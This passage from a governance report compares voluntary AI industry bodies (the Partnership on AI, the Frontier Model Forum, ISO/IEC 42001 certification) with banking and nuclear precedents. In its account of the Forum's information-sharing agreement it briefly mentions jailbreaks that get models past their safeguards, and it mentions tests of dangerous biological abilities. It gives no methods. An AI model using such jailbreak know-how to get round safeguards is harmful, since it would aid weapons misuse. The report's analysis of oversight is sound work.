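The BSB had legitimacy but no hold on its members. The president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had called its survey "a terrific tool". When the BSB closed, the FCA's chief executive praised it for "taking huge strides to improve culture", according to Financial Planning Today's *Financial Services Culture Board to close* (2023). But no regulator required banks to belong, and a bank that left kept its insurance, whereas an American utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance.

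Regulators can also survey staff themselves. Australia's banking regulator, APRA, piloted a survey modelled partly on the BSB's but focused on attitudes to risk, according to Starling Insights. Unlike the BSB, a regulator doesn't have to persuade firms to renew their membership every year, but employees and directors may be less candid with an authority that can punish the firm.

### A staff survey at AI developers

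Wasil and colleagues propose IAEA-style assessments for AI developers, which would include a staff survey. The BSB's experience suggests what that survey would need.

An outside organisation would have to put the same questions to every developer and collect the answers directly. Many of the BSB's questions would need only light editing. The BSB asked whether risk and compliance were respected functions in the firm, and the organisation could ask the same about safety teams. The questions about concerns that people had wanted to raise could stay almost unchanged. They would be especially useful in the weeks before a launch, when a deadline makes it hardest to object. The questions about customers would need more work, because an AI system can harm people who have never used it.

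Anonymity would be harder to protect at AI developers than at banks. The BSB would not publish results for groups of fewer than ten respondents, and a developer's most important safety team might be smaller than that. The BSB also needed at least five firms for a comparison. Its survey carried on in a weaker form as large banks left one after another over several years, but if six frontier developers took part and two dropped out, the remaining four could no longer be compared under that rule. The developers would therefore need to commit to taking part for several years or have a regulator that required it.

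## The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI admits organisations from outside the industry as members. Only financial firms could join the Banking Standards Board, although half of its early directors came from outside finance. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined its board a few months later. Non-profits concerned with privacy and human rights joined in 2017, as Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* reported. The Partnership is the oldest large body of its kind in AI, so it has had the most time to change how its corporate members behave.

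### Members, directors and money

By June 2026 the Partnership had 142 members, or "partners", according to the Partnership on AI's *Our Partners*. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with the BBC, UNICEF, many universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Frontier developers are a small minority of the members, and the list does not include Anthropic and xAI, which are among the most important, or the chipmaker Nvidia.

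Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of seats on the Partnership on AI's board, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The founding chairman, Eric Horvitz, came from Microsoft, and a later chairman, Jerremy Holland, came from Apple. Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, has since succeeded Holland. Staff produce the papers with advice from partners on steering committees and working groups, and no single partner can dictate the result.

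Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025, and philanthropists supplied the rest. The Partnership on AI's tax return for 2024, *Form 990* (2026), shows revenue of about $9.0m, roughly a twelfth of INPO's budget. Companies can't reserve their main donations for particular projects, which limits their influence over the agenda. But a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still give less the following year.

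The Partnership lists several ways for partners to take part, such as attending meetings, joining committees, helping to write recommendations and adopting them. The list does not include inspections, ratings or penalties, so a partner could attend every meeting without changing its practices.

Much of the Partnership's recent work has little to do with frontier safety. In 2025 it published three reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and started a programme on AI and human relationships. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it also set up committees for Europe and for businesses that use AI, and a council of experts to advise on the independence of its work. In February 2026 the Partnership announced a forum with the bank JPMorganChase on how businesses should govern AI.

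### Who wrote the deployment guidance

The Partnership's most relevant output for frontier developers is its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. One of the Partnership's steering committees began discussing the subject in 2022. Drafting formally began at a workshop that IBM co-hosted in April 2023, and a working group continued it over the summer.

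People from more than 40 institutions contributed. The Partnership on AI names 15 members of the working group, whereas in 2020 it rarely disclosed who had contributed to its position papers. Eight of the 15 worked for technology companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research institutes and non-profits, and two were Partnership staff. Companies therefore had a narrow majority in the group, although they hold only half the seats on the board.

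The Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit. It expected to publish an updated version the following spring. In July 2024 it issued a separate document on models that anyone can download. That November it published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), which extends the 2023 guidance to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

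The guidance carries a disclaimer that it "should not be read as representing views from the individual contributors or organizations", so OpenAI's employee could help write a rule without committing OpenAI to follow it.

### What developers should do under it

A developer first chooses a category for its model on the Partnership's website, from narrow tools such as music generators to frontier models. It then chooses how it will release the model, for example as a download or through a service that the developer controls. The website then lists the guidelines that apply, most of which have "baseline" practices that set a minimum and "recommended" practices that go further. All 22 guidelines apply to frontier models that the developer releases with restricted access.

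The table gives four of them, with the baseline practice where the guidance specifies one.

| Subject | What the developer should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for testing | Publish a "Pre-Systems Card" describing planned tests and risk management before developing the model | Whether the card exists and when it appeared |
| Outside testing | Give external researchers sufficient access, computing power and time before release | Whether testing took place, but "sufficient" has no definition |
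| Data workers | Pay people who label data more than their local living wage, or hire contractors who do | Wages, if the developer or contractor opens its records |
| Retirement | Set criteria for withdrawing a model | Whether criteria exist, if the developer publishes them |

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) also recommends that developers release frontier models in stages and restrict access "until adequate safeguards are demonstrated". This is a lot to ask, particularly of a company that wants to let anyone download its models. But the guidance does not define "adequate" or specify who decides. Developers could meet many of the guidelines in very different ways, much as chemical companies could satisfy Responsible Care's pollution code by choosing their own goals.

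The Partnership describes the guidance as a framework for further work, not "a comprehensive set of instructions". Unlike a formal standards committee, it has not produced a text precise enough for an auditor to use in certifying a company.

### Whether developers adopted it

The Partnership has published too little for outsiders to tell which developers follow the guidance. In 2023 it planned to bring together a group that would apply the guidance and publish case examples or analysis every year. In July 2026 its website still described that plan in the future tense. An August 2026 copy of *Workstream*, the Partnership's list of its posts about the guidance, had no yearly case examples from companies and nothing newer than November 2024.

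The Partnership has obtained such reports on another subject, synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered with AI). Eighteen organisations that support its synthetic media framework, including Google, submitted case studies about it. Companies may choose flattering cases, but outsiders at least learn who claims to follow the framework and can question the claim.

Endorsements of the deployment guidance are less useful. All ten people quoted praising it on the Partnership's website had served on the Partnership's board or a committee, or had helped write the guidance. None promised that their employer would follow it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the guidance in its catalogue of AI tools, which is a sign of recognition but not of use.

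Even if a developer did everything on the list, the guidance might not be the reason. The Partnership wanted developers to share good practices they already had, so some of the guidelines probably describe what the contributors' employers were doing anyway. Leading developers had also just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. When a company publishes its safety test results, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these influences led it to do so.

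The Pre-Systems Card would make a better test. If several developers began publishing their testing plans before training a model, and no law or other code called for it, the guidance would be a likely cause. Researchers could compare how often such cards come from companies that helped draft the guidance and from similar companies that did not, although the companies that helped were probably already more interested in safety.

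The Partnership's progress report on documentation comes closest to a follow-up on the guidance. It examines how developers document their models' effects after release, and the American standards agency NIST has cited it. But documentation is only one part of the guidance, and a study of it can't show whether developers delayed a release or gave outside testers enough time.

### Access Now's resignation

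Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the Partnership around 2019 hoping to create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards must accompany them.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said Access Now had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. According to the letter, Access Now also left because it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that members disagreed too much for the Partnership ever to support one.

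Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, but her examples were weak. Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes, which is not the same as changing their own products, and she would not name the companies that had taken part in other work on fairness and transparency.

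Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. It had produced educational material on facial recognition without taking a position on its use, but it had opposed algorithms that help courts decide whether to hold defendants before trial. Amazon and Microsoft, which had helped fund the Partnership from the start, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, but neither was known for selling pretrial algorithms. Two cases can't prove that the Partnership avoided offending its funders, but the pattern could make it harder for the Partnership to win critics' trust.

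In June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice, both companies announced temporary halts to selling facial recognition to American police. If the protests caused the halts, outside pressure achieved in weeks something the Partnership had not asked for.

### Breadth and the strength of demands

A common claim about bodies like the Partnership is that a broad membership earns outsiders' trust but leads to weaker demands on companies.

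The Partnership's breadth has attracted some outsiders. Foundations and other donors pay for nearly half of its work, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute has joined. The ACLU, which has campaigned against facial recognition, remained a member after Access Now left. An ACLU lawyer called the Partnership's deployment guidance "a critical contribution to public discussion", but added that new regulation was urgent.

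VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them appears among the partners in the 2025 annual report. They may have left for different reasons from Access Now's. Their absence still weakens the Partnership's claim to speak for civil society, because they are among the groups whose approval would do most to persuade a sceptical public.

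A larger group finds it harder to agree on strict demands. If each participant independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a tough rule, all the participants will accept it 59 per cent of the time in a group of five, but only 21 per cent of the time in a group of 15. Under the disclaimer on the deployment guidance, the text doesn't represent the contributors' views, so the Partnership can publish a rule that some of them dislike, but none of their employers will have agreed to obey it.

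Campaigners can also add demands that companies would have left out. The guidance covers data workers' pay, human rights and environmental effects, and its living-wage rule is more specific than most of its safety rules. Developers meeting alone would have had less reason to include that rule. For help with safety evaluations, the guidance refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum, which only developers can join.

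The industrial cases are also evidence against blaming broad membership for weak standards. Responsible Care's codes and the oil industry's standards were weak even though only companies belonged to the associations that wrote them. INPO's membership was just as narrow, but it could demand more because an insurer and a regulator backed it.

The Partnership's demands on developers are therefore weak mainly because a company loses little by ignoring them. Removing the campaigners would not change that. Its broad membership probably does weaken the Partnership on questions like facial recognition, where some members sell a technology that others want to ban. On safety testing, where members disagree less about the aim, the Partnership could ask its corporate partners to report each year on the 22 guidelines, and it could publish the names of those that refuse.

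### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence get their standing from King Charles, who convened the discussions behind them, rather than from a membership. He gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts international discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, according to The National. Two of these major companies are missing from the Partnership's list. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, stays under human control and is "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. They also state that developers and deployers "should share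 a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". They are not designed to shape regulation, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes them as a set of values and limits for judging choices about AI. The King asked for their "rapid and practical implementation", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, but accounts of the launch mention no reporting or inspection to show whether companies comply.

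## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum admits only companies that build frontier models or deploy them at scale, so the campaigners and universities that belong to the Partnership on AI cannot join. It still had only those six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, described its work to a congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

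A group this small can safely discuss subjects that a broad partnership could not, such as how to trick a model into helping someone make a weapon. The Forum focuses on severe risks to the public, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

### Who can join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets these conditions for a company that wants to join:

- It must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
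- It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must review the safety of its models throughout their lives, and those reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release.
- It must support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders.
- It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

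The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for this purpose, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the current leader and still qualify if its best model outperforms everything that was already in wide use a year ago.

Several well-known developers are outside the Forum, including five of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026): xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The Forum's entry conditions would probably exclude most of the five, though this is only an inference from the conditions, and some of the companies may not want to join. The Index criticises Mistral and the three Chinese companies for not publishing a full safety framework. Forum members must acknowledge frontier risk, and the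 Index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing it down. xAI has published a framework, but the Index finds no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

Checking companies before they join helps the Forum avoid a problem that Responsible Care had, where heavily polluting firms could join to improve their reputations. But it also leaves the Forum with no leverage over the developers whose safety practices look weakest.

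### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the same legal form as a trade association. Representatives of the member companies make up its board. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), at least four of the six directors worked in policy or public affairs, and none was a chief executive. INPO's board, by contrast, consists largely of the chief executives of the companies it evaluates. A policy director can report the Forum's concerns to senior managers, but usually can't order an engineering team to delay a launch.

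In *Our purpose* (2023), the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board of outsiders from diverse backgrounds. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its revenue was $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member. That revenue is a third of the Partnership on AI's and less than a thirtieth of INPO's budget, and it would not pay for many inspections.

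The Forum has a policy against lobbying, as INPO does, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. But he also said that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks instead of creating entirely new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in whether policymakers follow this advice, though the advice is much milder than the American Petroleum Institute's campaigns against safety rules.

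### Reports, working groups and grants

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The first four reports, all from 2025, explain how to put a safety framework into practice. They cover testing a model for dangerous abilities, deciding what level of ability should trigger extra precautions, choosing those precautions, and using outside assessors. The fifth, published in February 2026, applies safety frameworks to advanced cyberattacks.

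Working groups supply much of the material for the briefs. The biology group brings together experts from the member companies and outside specialists. It has described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It has also proposed sorting safety test results into those a developer should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help an attacker. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes a similar precaution, in which experts review material on cyber threats before the Forum releases it.

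These publications are more technical than the Partnership's deployment guidance, but none of their titles mentions safety culture, staff who raise concerns, or who inside a company can stop a launch. The Forum helps members decide what to test for, but its publications largely omit the organisational problems that INPO examines at every plant.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12m research fund that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until 2025, when the institute decided to close and the Forum took over.

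One grant went to SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus experiment. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. The test can reveal a dangerous capability, but each developer decides how to respond.

### The information-sharing agreement

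In March 2025, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about certain dangers. The agreement limits sharing to member companies and to three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and corrupted training data |
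| Threats to models | Likely attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
| Dangerous abilities | Helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in harmful ways |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says members may use the information they receive only for nine safety or security purposes, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents.

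If testers at one company find a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the company can send the jailbreak to the other five through the Forum. They can try it on their own models and strengthen their safeguards if it works, but they may not use it to make a more competitive product. The exchange is valuable because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

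The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update does not give the number of items members shared or weaknesses they fixed, or name the companies that contributed. The May 2026 brief claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but does not describe any.

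*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, notes that the full agreement is not public, so the commenter could not tell how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. Enforcement matters because a member could break the rules without others noticing. For example, an engineer who learns that a rival's model has a surprising ability might use that knowledge in ordinary product work.

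A member could also free ride by reading the others' warnings and sending none. The Forum's published descriptions do not mention a minimum contribution. The Forum could publish how many warnings each member sent in a year and how many led to a fix, without the danger of publishing working jailbreaks. Outsiders could then see whether all six members were contributing.

The most specific public account of cooperation through the Forum is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). It reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies share information to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model in violation of that company's terms. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, so there is a safety reason to stop it. The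 companies also want to stop competitors from copying expensive products. Responsible Care likewise seems to have done more about accidents, which cost its members money, than about pollution.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. Chinese developers are unlikely to be among the first partners as long as American members suspect them of copying.

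### After a company joins

INPO's teams regularly evaluate every member's plants, but the Forum's published conditions do not provide for inspections after a company joins. They also do not mention ratings or a way to expel a member. A company that stopped publishing its safety guidelines would no longer meet the entry conditions, but the conditions do not specify who would check or what would happen next. All six companies that had joined were still members in June 2026.

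Members leaving may be a bigger risk to the Forum than having to expel them. If the three-year funding commitment applied to the founders from July 2023, it ran out in July 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of the founders plan a separate standards body modelled on FINRA. They could belong to both, but if they left the Forum, its sharing agreement would lose value with each departure, just as the Banking Standards Board's survey became less useful as large banks dropped out.

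### What aviation does with mistakes

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examines what the Forum and a government-backed consortium on AI safety can learn from aviation and nuclear power. It draws four lessons from each industry, using accident statistics, case histories, regulators' documents and expert assessments. It makes five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. Overall, it concludes that voluntary programmes can apply companies' expertise and resources to new risks.

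Much of aviation's voluntary safety work consists of collecting small mistakes before they cause a crash. In the United States, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, do this through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing:

1. Pilots and other staff report their own errors. They can generally avoid punishment for an honest mistake if they report it promptly.
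2. Equipment on board records ordinary flights, including details such as how fast and how steeply each plane came in to land.
3. Airlines contribute both kinds of information to a shared system that protects the identities of the people involved.
4. Analysts look for patterns across airlines. The industry and the FAA can then agree on a remedy and use later data to see whether it worked.

Suppose 12 airlines each record three unusually steep approaches to the same airport in a year. Each airline might blame its own pilots, but together they have 36 such approaches, which suggests that something about the airport's landing procedure is the cause.

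Information shared under the Forum's agreement could reveal similar patterns in jailbreaks and attacks. But the agreement focuses on models and their attackers, and none of its categories clearly covers a developer's own lapses, such as skipping a safety test to meet a launch date. In aviation, employees' admissions of their own mistakes are one of the main sources of information.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government of a serious event. It argues that voluntary channels are usually better for near misses and early warning signs, because a law requiring reports of every minor problem could bury the important ones and make companies less candid. Experience in aviation supports the idea that people report more when they have less to fear. If the Forum extended its agreement to near misses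 inside companies, it could start to influence safety culture as well as technical defences.

Developers would still have to worry about lawsuits and competitors. The Forum, unlike the FAA, also could not compel a company to fix a serious problem.

Simpson and colleagues also chose two industries where industry groups are widely thought to have helped. In nuclear power, INPO worked alongside a powerful regulator and an insurer, and aviation's programme includes its regulator. The chemical and offshore oil programmes were under less pressure and had weaker results, so success in aviation and nuclear power does not show that voluntary work would succeed at the Forum. The paper's recommendations to regulators are a reason to treat the Forum as one part of a larger system.

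### Members and non-members compared

The AI Safety Index is the most direct comparison of Forum members with other developers. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, test results and companies' survey answers until 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, then graded the companies in each area, and the final scores are averages of their assessments. The panel did not grade Amazon or Microsoft.

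| Company | Forum member | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
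| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

On a scale from 0 to 4.3, the four members averaged 2.07 and the five other companies averaged 0.64. Every member also scored higher than every non-member on governance. But the members' scores varied widely. Meta, which had belonged to the Forum for two years, scored closer to Z.ai than to Google DeepMind.

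Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened when people reported problems. The last matters because the policy alone can give employees a poor idea of the risk of speaking up. The Index describes the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, for example, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

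The better-ranked members have governance problems too. The Index advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Peer reviewers could investigate both issues by asking what happened the last time safety staff opposed a launch.

The Future of Life Institute, which assigns the grades, is not neutral. It campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Companies earn credit in its Index for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. All four graded members answered the survey, but Z.ai was the only non-member that did. These indicators can't explain all of the members' lead, because they belong to the information-sharing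 area and members also lead on governance.

Selection better explains the gap. To join the Forum, a company must already publish safety guidelines, review its models and support outside testing, and many of the same practices count toward a company's score on the Index. Members would score higher even if membership had no effect on them. The Index also began after Meta joined, so it can't show whether Meta improved when it joined.

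The gap is less clear in the current harms category, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and how companies respond to serious incidents. Meta and DeepSeek got a D−, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C−. These grades are a reason to doubt that good documents always go with less harmful products, though they are not a fair test of the Forum, which works mainly on risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

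Changes in grades over time are only slightly more informative. Between the winter and summer editions, one member's overall grade rose, one fell and two stayed the same, while three of the four non-members with earlier grades fell. Membership might have helped companies maintain their standards, but the grades do not isolate the Forum's effect because the Forum existed throughout this period and the Index added two indicators.

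The Frontier Model Forum also claims a key role in pioneering safety frameworks. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and so did xAI, which is not a Forum member. The deadlines may therefore explain much of what members did, although the Forum's technical reports could still have improved the content of their frameworks.

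Jailbreaks would provide a better test because outsiders can try them. Researchers could measure how long a jailbreak kept working on other developers' models after one developer had fixed it, both before and after the agreement of March 2025. If that time fell much more for members than for non-members, the agreement would be a likely cause. Members may have improved their safety teams faster for other reasons, but this comparison would still measure the Forum's work much more directly than a letter grade does.

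### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

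The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies cited competition as a reason. These four were the only Forum members it graded. Their retreat is evidence that the Forum did not hold them to their earlier promises. Comparing them with companies that never made such a pledge would be unfair, however, because those companies had no promise to withdraw.

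Anthropic does not appear to have broken any published condition of membership. The Forum requires safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, but a company can conduct these without promising to stop developing models. If other members objected privately to the change, they did not prevent it. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president could tell the utility's directors that their executives had failed to meet INPO's standards, but the Forum has no published standard on when a developer must pause.

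A pledge that depends on what competitors do may still be sincere, because a developer that pauses alone may lose its position to a less careful rival without making the world much safer. As in the six-firm example, the remedy would be for developers to exchange promises and have someone check that they are kept.

By summer 2026, some developers were asking for an arrangement of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. As the Index points out, the three companies would act only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They had not settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

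The Forum could help draft those terms, because its working groups already study when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. It would need legal advice on how far competitors may agree to hold back their products, and it has no inspectors to check whether a company has stopped training. Even with legal advice and inspectors, its six members could not meet their own condition for a pause without xAI and the leading Chinese developers.

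## Technical standards and certification for AI developers

xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers can stay outside the Frontier Model Forum at little cost. A technical standard can reach companies like these through their customers, if buyers favour suppliers that hold a certificate. To keep its sales, a company then has to hold the meetings and keep the records that the standard calls for, and in time managers may do so out of habit.

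The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, published it in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, so five of the Forum's six members have a certificate for at least part of their business. Neither Meta nor xAI is on CEPA's list. The list may be incomplete, but so far the certified companies seem to be largely the same ones that joined the Forum.

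### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of managers

Like the rules for offshore oil companies, ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a management system. A company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. According to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an annex contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. The company declares which apply to it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two certified companies can have quite different safeguards.

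*What is ISO 42001?*, an online guide, lists top management's commitment among the standard's main components. The structure ISO uses for all its management standards requires senior executives to set a policy, provide staff and money, and regularly review how well the system works. This review could serve some of the same purposes as board-level engagement because it shows internal audit results to the people who set launch dates, though those executives still decide how much weight to give the results.

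Certification runs as follows, according to Nexurion and Vaidya (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*:

1. The company decides which products, services and departments the system covers, and which controls apply.
2. In stage 1, auditors from a private certification firm check whether the company is ready for a full audit.
3. In stage 2, they sample evidence that the company really runs the system it has described.
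4. A panel at the certification firm that took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return during that time to check how the company monitors and improves its system, and to look at any AI systems it has added. An incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit.

ISO leaves inspections to certification firms. Schellman, for example, issued Anthropic's certificate, and an American board accredits Schellman. The company being certified chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

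A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is meant to guard against this by setting rules on the competence and impartiality of certification firms (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, said it would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. Some developers were certified before it was published. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate seven months earlier, so Google's auditors would have worked under the general rules for certification firms, which ISO/IEC 42006 supplements.

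BSI published ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain and also certifies companies to it, so it gains if many companies find the standard worth having and possible to meet.

### What a certificate does not test

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a management system, not a model. CEPA points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

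Suppose a company's procedure requires a risk committee to review safety tests before every launch. An auditor samples ten launches and finds ten signed reviews. The reviews are good evidence that the committee meets, but they are no evidence that the tests would have caught a dangerous ability or that the committee has ever stopped a launch.

| Question about a developer | Can a certification audit answer it? |
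|---|---|
| Is someone responsible for each AI system's risks? | Yes, for systems within the scope |
| Did the company assess risks when its procedure said it should? | Yes, for the cases that auditors sample |
| Did its tests look for the right dangers? | Only indirectly |
| Can its model help someone make a weapon? | No |
| Are staff afraid to object to a launch? | Only if someone tells the auditors |

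A certificate's scope matters as much as the audit behind it. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the models behind these products. OpenAI claims broader coverage. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that OpenAI's security page refers to its consumer and business products and models.

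BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* explains that companies include the AI services "most relevant to stakeholders" in the scope of their certification and may start with only a few. Only some also include their own internal use of AI. Omitting it could be serious for a frontier developer, because its staff may work with its most capable model for months before any customer does.

### The Appia Foundation

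A standard that leaves so much to the company is hard to audit consistently. The Appia Foundation aims to fix this by turning general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports shared software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 initial members:

- Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, computing platforms or chip designs.
- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their own products and services.
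- Nemko and Naaia work on testing, assessment and certification.
- Armilla AI insures AI systems.

Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

The Appia Foundation plans two layers of specifications, one on what a company must do and one on how to evaluate its compliance. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses a recruitment tool to illustrate the problem of shared responsibility. One company develops the language model, another adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer configures it. If a rejected candidate asks how the tool reached its decision, all four may be partly responsible.

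Under Appia's scheme, each of the four would demonstrate only what it controls. The other three could rely on the model developer's evidence instead of repeating its tests, which Appia calls "evidence pass-through". This would save a lot of work, but a weak assessment of one widely used model could end up in the files of thousands of companies that build on it.

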